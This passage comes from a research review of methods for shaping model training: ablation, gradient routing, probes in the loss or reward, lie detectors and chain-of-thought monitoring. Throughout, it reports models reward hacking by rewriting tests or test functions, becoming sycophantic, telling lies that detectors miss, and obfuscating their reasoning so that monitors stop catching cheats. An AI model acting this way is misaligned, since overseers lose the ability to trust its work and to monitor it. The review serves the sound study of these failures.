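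The reader predicted that the projection was steering toward misalignment in the model where removing activations was enough. A further test was consistent with this. The team member steered both models during training with a constant vector based on the average component that the projection removes. Subtracting the vector reduced misalignment in the model the prediction was about, and adding it reduced misalignment in the other. The vector had to be about three to five times the average component to recover most of the effect.

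Concept ablation fine-tuning therefore seems to have worked for different reasons in the two models. In the first, the projection supplied some of the misalignment, so the model had less to learn. In the second, the projection pushed the activations the wrong way for that, and the protection came from blocking the gradient. The team member could not fully explain why blocking the gradient failed in the first model. They suggested that later layers may have learned to read more from the same directions, or that the model had other misaligned directions it could easily use.

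### When the unwanted trait is the task

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests a similar projection on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and finds the directions before fine-tuning. The model processed the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The main directions of difference between the two passes formed the subspace to remove.

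After fine-tuning on bad advice, the model had a misalignment rate of 27.7% on general questions. The rate was 0.0% when the subspace was projected out throughout fine-tuning, and 27.5% when a random subspace with the same number of dimensions was removed instead. The comparison with the random subspace does not control for how much of the model's activity was in each subspace.

The projection also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Its score for giving such advice in the training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The two results are not independent, because the same judge's alignment ratings determined both. They could also plausibly go together because giving reckless advice about one subject may already require the reckless persona, so removing the persona leaves the model no way to fit the data. In the experiments by Casademunt's team, by contrast, a model wrote insecure code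 without adopting a persona.

The same study tried projecting the subspace out of the weight updates instead of the activations. Misalignment was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it. McGrath's pirate example and the gradient experiment by Grant's team also show that a model can learn a trait even after researchers delete one component of its gradient. The only exception is one of the two models in the table above, so blocking gradients alone looks unreliable.

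Projection also gives different results from subtracting a fixed vector. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from the misaligned direction made it more misaligned after training. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they also projected the direction out in models of two sizes, and misalignment fell in both. This fits how the two operations work, since a model can cancel a fixed subtraction by producing more of the misaligned direction, but projection removes however much it produces.

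### Edits built into the weights

Researchers can also build a projection into a model once and leave it there. If a matrix $W$ writes to the residual stream, they replace it with

$$W'=W-d\,(d^\top W)$$

The model then writes nothing along $d$ and needs no extra computation when it runs. However, the edit does not constrain the weights during later fine-tuning, so gradient descent can undo it.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested how well such edits last. They took five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and removed or weakened the direction for refusing harmful requests. In separate copies, they strengthened a direction for brief answers. They then trained all the weights on ordinary data, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The averages over the five models were:

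| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of a brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 107.8 tokens |
| After the edit | 0.06 | 60.7 tokens |
| After the edit and supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 68.6 tokens |
| After the edit and reinforcement learning | 0.07 | 59.4 tokens |

Supervised fine-tuning brought back most of the refusals but hardly reversed the edit. The team measured the size of the weights along $d$ before the edit, after it, and after further training. On average, training reversed only 0.4% of the change across all runs, and 1.0% in the runs where refusal returned after supervised fine-tuning. Training changed the weights along $d$ 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but these changes were almost at right angles to the pattern of weights that the edit had removed.

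The models most likely routed around the edit. They had already learned to refuse, and Glass and colleagues suggest that existing circuits may have taken over, as backup heads do when researchers delete a name mover head. Glass and colleagues did not trace the new path or test whether removing $d$ again would stop the refusals. They also measured the size of the weights rather than the weights' effect. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a small change along the old direction could still matter.

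Whether an edit lasted seems to have depended partly on what the training data rewarded. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were explicit refusals, which directly taught the model to do what the edit had suppressed. The data contained little that clearly opposed brief answers, and brevity survived better on average. But one model, SOLAR, still returned to its original answer length, and Qwen went most of the way back. The team did not vary the number of refusals in the data, so it is unclear how many are needed to undo an edit.

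The two procedures used different datasets and settings and presented the opposing signal differently, so the contrast between 0.61 and 0.07 does not show that reinforcement learning undoes edits less than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate complete refusals. The reinforcement learning data included a similar share of harmful requests, but the model wrote its own responses, and a reward model gave harmful ones a low score. The edited models initially refused only 6% of harmful requests, so they probably wrote few refusals for the reward to reinforce. Longer training or a stronger reward might have restored refusal.

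### Sending unwanted learning to a removable part

Deleting a direction during training can leave a gap between what the network produces and what the data ask for, and gradient descent then works to close it. Gradient routing keeps every route open during training but controls which weights each example can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe a version with three steps:

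1. They add extra neurons to some layers.
2. On examples of the unwanted behaviour, they block or reverse updates to the original neurons in those layers, so the extra neurons do the learning.
3. After training, they delete the extra neurons.

In the two-route example, let $r$ be a weight that researchers keep and $f$ a weight they can delete. Both start at 0, and the training target is an unwanted output of 1. Examples that researchers have flagged train only $f$, which rises to 1. If an unflagged example comes next, the output is already 1, so the error is 0 and $r$ does not change. Deleting $f$ then removes the behaviour. If the unflagged examples came first, both weights would rise to $\frac12$, and half of the behaviour would remain after $f$ was deleted.

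Real training mixes flagged and unflagged examples, so some of the behaviour can leak into the weights that researchers keep. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this leak by training a small model on English and Spanish stories and routing the Spanish into removable weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The unlabelled Spanish had mostly changed the removable weights, which already held the relevant knowledge. Cloud's team had predicted this effect and called it absorption, a term this report uses in a different sense.

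In a second test, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn it, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered text. A model that learned biology normally and then went through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 50. Routing carried a penalty equivalent to about 5% of the training compute.

Tests in 2026 used larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a language model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, so that developers could serve versions with different abilities from one training run. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module gave results close to training a separate model on filtered data. The removed knowledge was also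 harder to relearn than after ordinary unlearning, though the test allowed only about half a million tokens of relearning. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Text on hazardous subjects updates only a set of removable experts. General text trains the original experts with the removable ones switched off, which should make the hazardous knowledge already in the original experts decay.

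*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on cheating in reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return each solution with the code that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by deleting the rule that it use each number only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the replaced checks. When the researchers penalised the cheating it detected, the model stopped replacing checks but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts.

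With routing, the researchers left the reward unchanged and let flagged attempts update only the removable part. During training, the model replaced checks in up to 38% of its attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable part, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero. In a version that allowed no cheating, the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. A model trained with the same two parts but no routing still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion.

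The undetected cheats did not spread partly because the model was already earning the reward with the detected one, so switching offered little advantage. That explanation does not apply to a further experiment, in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a fixed set of recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When explicitly told to cheat, the finished model did so in none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data did so in about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods, including routing, produced little cheating. Each result came from a single training run.

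Routing also has drawbacks. If the model cheats in every attempt, it never practises honest solutions. Useful skills can also end up in the removable part and disappear with it. To reduce this loss, Ward and colleagues sometimes trained the model with the removable part switched off. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell to almost nothing in two of six toy environments. They also chose monitors with simple blind spots and tasks in which penalties were known to fail, so the experiments don't show how often routing would beat a penalty in practice.

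### When the network takes another route

Redirection and rerouting can happen together, as they did in the bird classifier studied by Fel and colleagues. They penalised the classifier for depending on the direction that represented the background, which is a milder intervention than removing it. When they kept the penalised direction fixed, the classifier became more accurate on birds in unusual settings, but it also began to represent the background along a new direction that the penalty did not cover. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this change and raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from about 85% to 95%. The right interval depends on how quickly the network rebuilds the feature, which it does faster at a higher learning rate.

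The classifier could use the bird instead of the background, and the models trained on insecure code could learn a narrower lesson. When the network has an alternative like these, removing a direction can redirect learning even if the projection is imperfect, because the network gains little by relearning what was removed. Refusal was different because some fine-tuning examples rewarded it directly and no other behaviour would have fitted them as well. Under those conditions, a network is likely to compensate for the removal if it still has a way to do so. If it doesn't, it may fail to learn the task, as the model trained on bad advice apparently did.

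The training loss recovers under both redirection and rerouting, so researchers cannot tell them apart from the loss alone. They have to test the model on examples where the wanted and unwanted solutions give different answers. Casademunt's team did this by reversing the misleading clues.

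## Putting a probe in the loss or the reward

When researchers penalise a probe's score and the score falls, the network may have stopped the behaviour or hidden it, and often it has done some of both. A falling score does not distinguish between these, and neither does a recovering loss.

### A hidden route and an honest one

Suppose a network's output is $a+h+s$ and the target is 1. Bad behaviour can run through a seen route $a$, which the probe reads, or a hidden route $h$, which the probe does not read. An honest solution $s$ does the task equally well. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the seen route, the loss is

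$$L=\tfrac12(a+h+s-1)^2+\tfrac12\lambda a^2$$

Training starts from $a=1$ and $h=s=0$, so the network does the whole task by misbehaving in view of the probe. The output is correct, which means that only the penalty has a gradient, and $a$ begins to fall. The output then drops below 1, and the shortfall pushes $h$ and $s$ up with equal force. They grow in proportion to their learning rates, $\eta_h$ and $\eta_s$, until

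$$a=0\qquad\quad h=\frac{\eta_h}{\eta_h+\eta_s}\qquad\quad s=\frac{\eta_s}{\eta_h+\eta_s}$$

If the learning rates are 1 and 9, $h$ ends at 0.1 and $s$ at 0.9. The probe's score is zero, but a tenth of the output still comes from misbehaviour. A larger $\lambda$ makes $a$ fall faster but doesn't change the split. If the network has no honest route to learn, all of the misbehaviour ends up hidden.

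The learning rates represent how readily training finds each route. They decide the outcome here only because both routes have the same final loss. If hiding carries a small penalty, which adds $\frac12\kappa h^2$ to the loss, $h$ slowly shrinks to zero and the honest route replaces the hidden one. If the honest route carries the penalty instead, $s$ shrinks and the hidden route replaces it. A short experiment may therefore measure which route the network learns faster, while a long one measures which route has the lower loss.

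### Removing attributes from text

Researchers met the hidden route years before they used probes to make language models safer. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to train text classifiers whose internal representations did not reveal attributes of the writer, such as race or gender. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the attribute from the representation, and the main network learned to do its task while making the adversary fail. If the two have losses $L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$, the adversary minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$ and the network minimises

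$$L_{\text{task}}-\lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was little better than chance. But when Elazar and Goldberg trained new classifiers on the finished representations, these recovered information that the adversary had missed. The adversary had been updated throughout training, so it didn't miss the information because it was frozen. However, it was trained on a representation that kept changing to defeat it, while the new classifiers were trained on a fixed one. Fel and colleagues cite this work as one source of the concern about training against internal representations.

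The result was a failure for anyone who wanted to protect the writers' privacy. It is better for developers who want to monitor a language model, because they need the information to remain readable after training. But they also need the model's behaviour to change, and a readable representation does not show that it has.

### Passing gradients through the probe

In their toxicity study, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a model without safety training, on 10,000 toxic online comments. They wanted it to learn from the text without becoming more toxic. Before training, 22% of its responses to toxic comments were toxic. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that included a probe's toxicity score in the loss. The table's probe scores range from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

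| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes in turn | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The penalty made the training probes slightly less accurate, but retrained probes were as accurate as they would have been without it. Wehner and Fritz think that fine-tuning lowered the scores of toxic and harmless responses alike and mostly preserved their ranking, so a new threshold restores much of the lost accuracy. The benefit was also small, a difference of three responses out of 100 in a single run. Making the penalty a thousand times heavier barely helped, as the three-weight example would predict. The fine-tuning data rewarded toxic text at every step, and the model could not predict the data well without producing such text.

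*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes the opposite case, because nothing in its models' training rewarded the harmful answers. Training against frozen probes still left harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the penalty fell to zero. Changing the activations was evidently a quicker way to lower the penalty than changing the answers. In the example, retraining the probe to read $h$ as well extends the penalty to the hidden route, leaving only the honest one.

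*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found roughly that when it updated the probes after every step. In a separate experiment on dishonesty, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer while being pressured to contradict its beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several at once. New linear probes still scored 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty and 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, close to their scores on the original models. Safety researchers disagree about how much developers should conclude from such results.

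The honest answers were coherent and often challenged a false premise in the question. The harmless answers were stranger, and at most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained how to cook chicken fajitas, on the grounds that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish. Other models produced placeholder text or disrupted writing, which was especially common in the Mistral model. The probes penalised harmful content but did not specify what should replace it, so the easiest alternative was not always a good answer.

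The models trained on updated probes were, however, harder to make harmful by deleting the refusal direction. This attack raised an ordinary Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed theirs by between $-0.03$ and $+0.07$, presumably because their harmlessness did not depend on refusals.

### Rewards without gradients through the probe

When a probe's score is used only in the reward, training can't strengthen a way of evading the probe until it appears in the model's own attempts.

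*Steering RL Training* (2025), a project that Josh Engels and Neel Nanda advised, tested this on cheating in programming. Qwen3-4B had to solve coding problems, and a function called run_tests() checked its answers. The model could cheat by defining its own version of that function, which replaced the real one. Before training, it attempted this in 0.09% of responses. When trained without a countermeasure, it learned the trick within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models cheated 79% of the time.

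A response earned a reward of 0.5 for correctly formatted code and another 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if a monitor flagged it as cheating. When the monitor was a linear probe, none of three runs learned to cheat, and the finished models cheated 0% of the time. Three other runs used an artificial monitor, made by flipping a tenth of the true labels at random. One of these runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%.

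This seems odd, because the probe was only 80% accurate during training and the artificial monitor was 90% accurate. But the two made different mistakes. Each run with the probe produced at most three cheating responses out of about 51,000, so almost all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms. The artificial monitor missed a tenth of the cheats. On average, cheating therefore earned

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

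An honest but wrong answer earned 0.5. Honest attempts earned more on average because some succeeded, but the training algorithm compares attempts at the same problem, so cheating was the better choice on problems the model could not solve.

More generally, if the penalty is $P$ and the monitor catches a fraction $q$ of the cheats, cheating earns $3.5-Pq$, which is less than an honest failure earns only if $q>3/P$. With a penalty of 3, the monitor has to catch every cheat, while with a penalty of 4 it can miss up to a quarter of them. The team proposed this larger penalty as a remedy, but warned that it would also punish honest answers more severely when a monitor flags them by mistake. Random monitor errors are also less harmful than real ones, because a model cannot learn which cheats the monitor will miss.

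#### Screening and inoculation

Screening drops flagged responses from the update instead of penalising them, so the model learns nothing from them. Screening with the probe worked in two of three runs. Across all the monitors, cheating ended above 20% in four runs with screening and one with penalties. In one of the failures, the monitor discarded more than half of the responses, and the few cheats it missed made up most of what was left. Screening did less damage to the model's programming performance, which was about 2.3 percentage points higher than with penalties at the same monitor accuracy.

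Inoculation prompting gave modest and inconsistent protection. Some runs rarely cheated after the prompt was removed, while others cheated almost all the time, and the prompt that protected best also harmed programming most. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared inoculation with penalties in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to cheat from examples. Both reduced cheating to below 20%. Inoculation did so faster, but penalties preserved more of the model's genuine ability. Those penalties used some information about whether the model had really cheated, so we can learn little about probes from them.

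#### What happened in longer tests

*Steering RL Training* included only three runs of 200 steps for each method, and in most runs the model cheated either hardly at all or a great deal, so one more failure could have changed the ranking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, repeated the experiment with ten runs per method and up to 400 steps. They trained the probe on data from other settings, as a developer who did not know the loophole would have to. In most runs with this probe's penalty, the model still learned to cheat.

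A probe trained on cheating responses from the same environment suppressed cheating, both in repeats of the runs that had supplied its examples and in new runs. The successful 2025 probe was also trained on examples of this kind of cheating. The probes' training data therefore probably explains more of the difference between the two studies than the extra steps do, although the later probes also had a different design. Wong and colleagues also found that pressure from a reward alone can defeat some probes.

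Task difficulty affected cheating even without a monitor. All the runs on hard problems learned to cheat. When the team mixed in enough easier problems that the untrained model could solve about half of the set, only 60% of runs learned to cheat, and cheating began 70 steps later on average. The easiest-route view predicts this, because honest answers earn a reward more often when the problems are easier.

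Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, a more sensitive probe and screening in two other settings. In medical conversations, where the reward partly favoured agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the combination reduced this agreement by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the incentive, while accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, it reduced hallucination by only about 9 points. The probe in that task caught roughly 30% of the cheating responses that emerged in training, far fewer than its performance on its own training data had suggested.

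The problems in the forbidden-file experiment by Fel and colleagues were particularly easy to solve honestly, because the target was always the lowest number in the range given in the prompt. A model that noticed this could get full reward without opening the file. With a probe's score in the reward or the loss, the share of problems solved honestly rose to between 96% and 98%. Removing the cheating attempts from training worked in only one run of three.

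Fel and colleagues then gave the models chess puzzles and stored the best move in a different file that the models were forbidden to open. The original model opened it in 30% of attempts, and the model that had learned to cheat at arithmetic opened it in 99%. The models trained with a probe each opened it in at most 0.4%. These models had never trained on chess, so they had learned something broader than avoiding one file.

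### Concept scores in the advantage

A probe normally needs labelled examples of the behaviour, and the experiments by Wong and colleagues show how much those examples matter. Wu and Tang (2026) tried to do without them in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday work that differed only in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem. They used the average difference in activations between the paired sentences as a shortcut direction. This direction distinguished coding attempts that cheated from those that did not with a score of 0.97, although none of the sentences was about code.

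They used this direction to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which could rewrite the tests for their own programs. The training algorithm computes an advantage for each attempt, which is how far its reward lies above the average for the same problem. Wu and Tang lowered the reward of attempts with a high shortcut score before this comparison. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's score exceeds the group's average, a positive $z$ changes the reward $r$ to

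$$r'=r\,(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z))\qquad\text{where}\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A successful cheat earns 3.5, and an honest program that runs but fails the tests earns 0.5. For a cheat with $z=1$, the new reward is 0.94 at $\alpha=1$, which is still more than the honest failure earns. At $\alpha=2$ it is $-1.62$. Any positive reward for an above-average attempt ($z>0$) becomes negative at $\alpha=2$, because $\sigma(z)$ is more than a half. Phi-4-mini's cheating rate was 84.0% at $\alpha=1$ and 24.9% at $\alpha=2$.

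| Training | Phi-4-mini, cheating | Llama-3.2-3B, cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Fixed deduction for each unit of $z$ | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Penalty from a language model judging the text | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Reward scaled down as above | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The method did not eliminate cheating, and the formula suggests why. The penalty depends on how an attempt's shortcut score compares with the rest of its group, so a cheating attempt with a below-average score keeps its full reward. If every attempt at a problem cheats, those with the lowest shortcut scores earn more reward than those with the highest. The penalty can also reduce the reward for honest solutions that happen to have high shortcut scores. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems after this training, up from 1.2% without a countermeasure but below the 15.2% it reached when it could not rewrite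 the tests.

Wu and Tang found that ordinary training and training that led to cheating hardly changed the shortcut direction. They did not report the same check for models trained with the penalty, so it is unclear whether the remaining cheats had become harder to detect.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

Developers can also use a probe earlier, to help decide which of two responses a model should prefer. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case in which human raters cannot recognise lies without help. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app, and the app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected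 lie $-1$.

If a detector catches a fraction $q$ of lies, a model that lied without regard to the detector would earn

$$2(1-q)-q=2-3q$$

on average. This is less than the 1 it would earn for the truth whenever $q$ is more than a third. A mediocre detector should therefore be enough to make indiscriminate lying a bad policy. But after reinforcement learning with a detector that caught 57% of lies, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 93% of its responses. It had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95%, it lied in 8%.

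The model switched abruptly between these outcomes at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%. Near that point, the penalty for departing from the starting model determined the result. A strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses. Staying close to the starting model kept the trained model honest because the starting model was already fairly honest, which not every model would be.

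Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of responses rather than ones the model writes during training. With realistic detectors, the resulting models lied less than 25% of the time. The labels contained the same incentive to deceive, but the model never tried out its own lies, so it had little chance to find ones the detector missed. This fits Byrnes's account of evasion without gradients.

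Wehner and Fritz also used DPO. For each prompt, their probe chose the least and the most toxic of five responses. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when a separate classifier chose by reading the text. Surprisingly, new probes did worst on the model trained with the text classifier's choices. They scored 0.770 on that model, 0.926 on the one trained with a single probe's choices, and 0.992 on the one trained with the choices of ten probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning a probe's preferences encourages a model to keep the features behind them. With one noisy run per method, the ranking may not hold, but training on choices made from text can also change what a probe reads.

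#### When no single response shows the trait

Scoring each response cannot help much if no individual response shows the unwanted trait. Fel and colleagues met this problem when they trained OLMo-3-7B on a standard set of preference pairs. Training made the model much more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected. Yet a language model that read the pairs found sycophancy in less than 1% of the responses, and more of it in the rejected responses than in the preferred. The preferred responses came from a much more sycophantic model than the rejected ones did, and OLMo probably learned the difference from the data as a whole.

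Putting the probe's score in the reward, filtering the data and inoculation prompting each did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything. Fel and colleagues had more success when they penalised the use of the sycophancy direction rather than its presence. They measured how much the model's preference between two responses depended on the activation along this direction, and added the square of that amount to the loss.

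The model then learned almost everything else in the data without becoming more sycophantic, and the method also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Gradients passed through the penalty, but the original direction's score at recognising sycophancy fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe still recognised it perfectly. A model can satisfy such a penalty without erasing or moving the concept, so long as its preferences do not depend on it.

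### Reading the text with a frozen copy

In Goodfire's hallucination experiment, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B so that the scores could not drift as the trained model changed. One probe marked the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimated whether each was false. When a claim looked false, the model decided in a separate context whether to keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes on the frozen copy scored the withdrawals and corrections, and these scores entered the reward. The team trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. To stop the model from exploiting a probe with nonsense, they multiplied the score by ratings of whether the reply was legible and on topic.

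The finished system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of the improvement did not come from the trained model alone:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model made fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text led it to make fewer false claims afterwards | 35 |
| The corrections themselves repaired false claims | 13 |

The 58% also depended on sampling 32 corrections for each suspect claim and using the probes to pick the best. The untrained model with the same probes and corrections in its text already achieved a reduction of around 31%. Training therefore made a real but modest change to the model's ordinary behaviour. The model made almost as many factual claims per answer after training (63.4) as before (63.6), so the change did not come from saying less.

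After 360 training steps, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. They picked out successful corrections equally well from either, although the team checked this in only one run. The probes for detecting false claims, which were not used in the reward, were correct for 85% of the claims they flagged and detected 56% of the false claims.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that behaviour was far easier to change than representations. Their set-up could not really test this, because the scores came from another network and the model gained nothing by changing its own representations. It is still useful to know that the probes kept working, because training on text might have disturbed them by accident, as it seems to have done in the toxicity study. But a probe can also keep working because the network has hardly changed. *Linear Probes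 Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) set aside several models trained by reinforcement learning for this reason. Their activations were almost identical to those of the models they started from, with cosines of at least 0.9998.

### How far a frozen copy differs from a text judge

If $y$ is the response, $f_{\theta_0}$ the frozen copy and $p$ the probe, the score is

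$$p\big(f_{\theta_0}(y)\big)$$

This formula depends on the trained model only through the text it wrote, so the frozen copy scores text much as a reward model does. Fel and colleagues' forbidden-file experiment shows this clearly, because its frozen reader was a different, larger model.

Prasad and colleagues sampled up to 256 corrections for each false claim and picked one, either with the probes or by having Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 samples, the corrections picked by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those picked by Gemma's ratings. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the corrections that its ratings did not reflect. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

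A probe that reads a frozen copy of the model is no harder to fool with text than any other judge. The detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiments also read the original model's activations, and reinforcement learning still produced lies that the detector missed. When Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against a much larger language model as the judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34% on the same responses.

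A probe on the frozen copy also cannot detect knowledge or intentions that the trained model does not reveal in its text. The probe can recognise a lie about something the original model had learned, but it may miss a lie if the trained model learned only later that the claim is false. Using a frozen copy therefore protects the trained model's activations from the pressure of training, but gives up the main reason for examining them.

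## Penalising the written chain of thought

Many language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text helps determine the answer, as activations do, but people can read it, so researchers can check directly whether a penalty has made it less revealing.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues also point out, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that one language model can monitor another's written reasoning without special training. This is because the word "elephant" means much the same in any model's reasoning, while each network may represent elephants with different activations. However, the text records only a small part of the computation and may leave out something important.

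### A monitor's verdict in the reward

The OpenAI team first used a monitor, GPT-4o, only to observe a stronger reasoning model as it trained on programming tasks that required making a set of tests pass. The reasoning model found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task: ending the program before all the tests had run, and skipping tests. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cheats when it read the reasoning and the actions, and 60% when it read only the actions. The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught only 12%, even when it read the reasoning.

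Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model on tasks where they could recognise one kind of cheating automatically. The model could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers restored the originals. In ordinary training, cheating became steadily more common. By halfway through training, the monitor, which now read only the reasoning, was catching almost all of it.

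In another run, the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. It produced more honest solutions and cheated less than the first model. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and this cheating was obfuscated, so the share that the monitor caught fell to near zero.

The penalty did more good than harm early in training. The researchers compared the penalised model with the ordinary one, which could make up to 32 attempts at each task, and kept the ordinary model's first answer that the monitor accepted. At first, the penalised model solved tasks honestly more often than the filtered model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised model's cheating rose quickly, while cheating among the filtered answers stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the ordinary model often failed in all 32 attempts to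 produce an answer that the monitor accepted.

An example with invented numbers shows why less cheating can still be a worse result. Suppose an ordinary model cheats in 60% of its attempts, and a monitor catches 95% of the cheats and never flags honest work. Among the accepted attempts, the share of cheats is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.05}{0.6\times0.05+0.4}\approx 7\%$$

If a penalty cuts cheating from 60% to 30% of attempts but leaves the monitor unable to catch any of it, 30% of the accepted attempts are cheats.

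Mowshowitz's rule predicts this pattern of early improvement followed by obfuscation. The cheats were simple, though, and the monitor had no access to the model's actions. Baker and colleagues suggest that a model may need to write out its reasoning to carry out more complex cheats, but expect this need to shrink as models improve.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces the result in openly available models. It uses two environments, one with an honest solution and one where only cheating earns the reward. Obfuscation appeared in both, so training can fail to find an honest solution even when one exists.

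### Penalising only the answer

Developers could respond by keeping the monitor away from the reasoning and penalising only what appears in the answer. But the penalty can still spill over into the reasoning, in the two ways that *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes. Let $z$ be the reasoning and $y$ the answer, let $T$ be the reward for completing the task, and let $P$ be a negative number when the answer contains something unwanted. Both depend only on the answer. In simplified form, reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

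$$(T+P)\,\nabla\log\pi(z)+(T+P)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid z)$$

The penalty $P$ appears in both terms. In the left-hand term, it acts on the reasoning that came before the answer. Reward targeting addresses this by deleting $P$ from that term. In the right-hand term, $P$ trains the answer, but it changes weights the model also uses to write the reasoning. To address this, the researchers use "mind and face", in which one model writes the reasoning and a separate model writes the answer.

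They tested both remedies on three tasks and averaged ten runs for each result, as their summary *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports:

| Task | What the penalty covered | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer that is available only in the script that checks it | Mentions of the script or of reading it | Fewer mentions, though the model still found the answer | Mentions returned and the reward stayed high |
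| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | It mostly returned, with the same reward |
| Answer questions whose answers appear in a hint | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions returned, but the reward fell close to zero |

The polynomial task is not a case of obfuscation, as the researchers acknowledged when a reader objected. The penalised behaviour was writing out the expanded derivative, so when this disappeared from the text, the model had stopped the behaviour and changed its method. In the other two tasks, the model could not reliably succeed without the behaviour it no longer mentioned in its reasoning.

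*Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, an earlier note by the same group, gives evidence that both mechanisms are at work, because separating the two models did not fully prevent the spillover. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that the note covered only one task and that the cheat needed little or no reasoning. The later experiments added tasks, but these also involve behaviour that a model can carry out without writing about it. The researchers say their findings are compatible with earlier work in which reasoning stayed informative on tasks that required it.

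### Whether obfuscation carries over to new tasks

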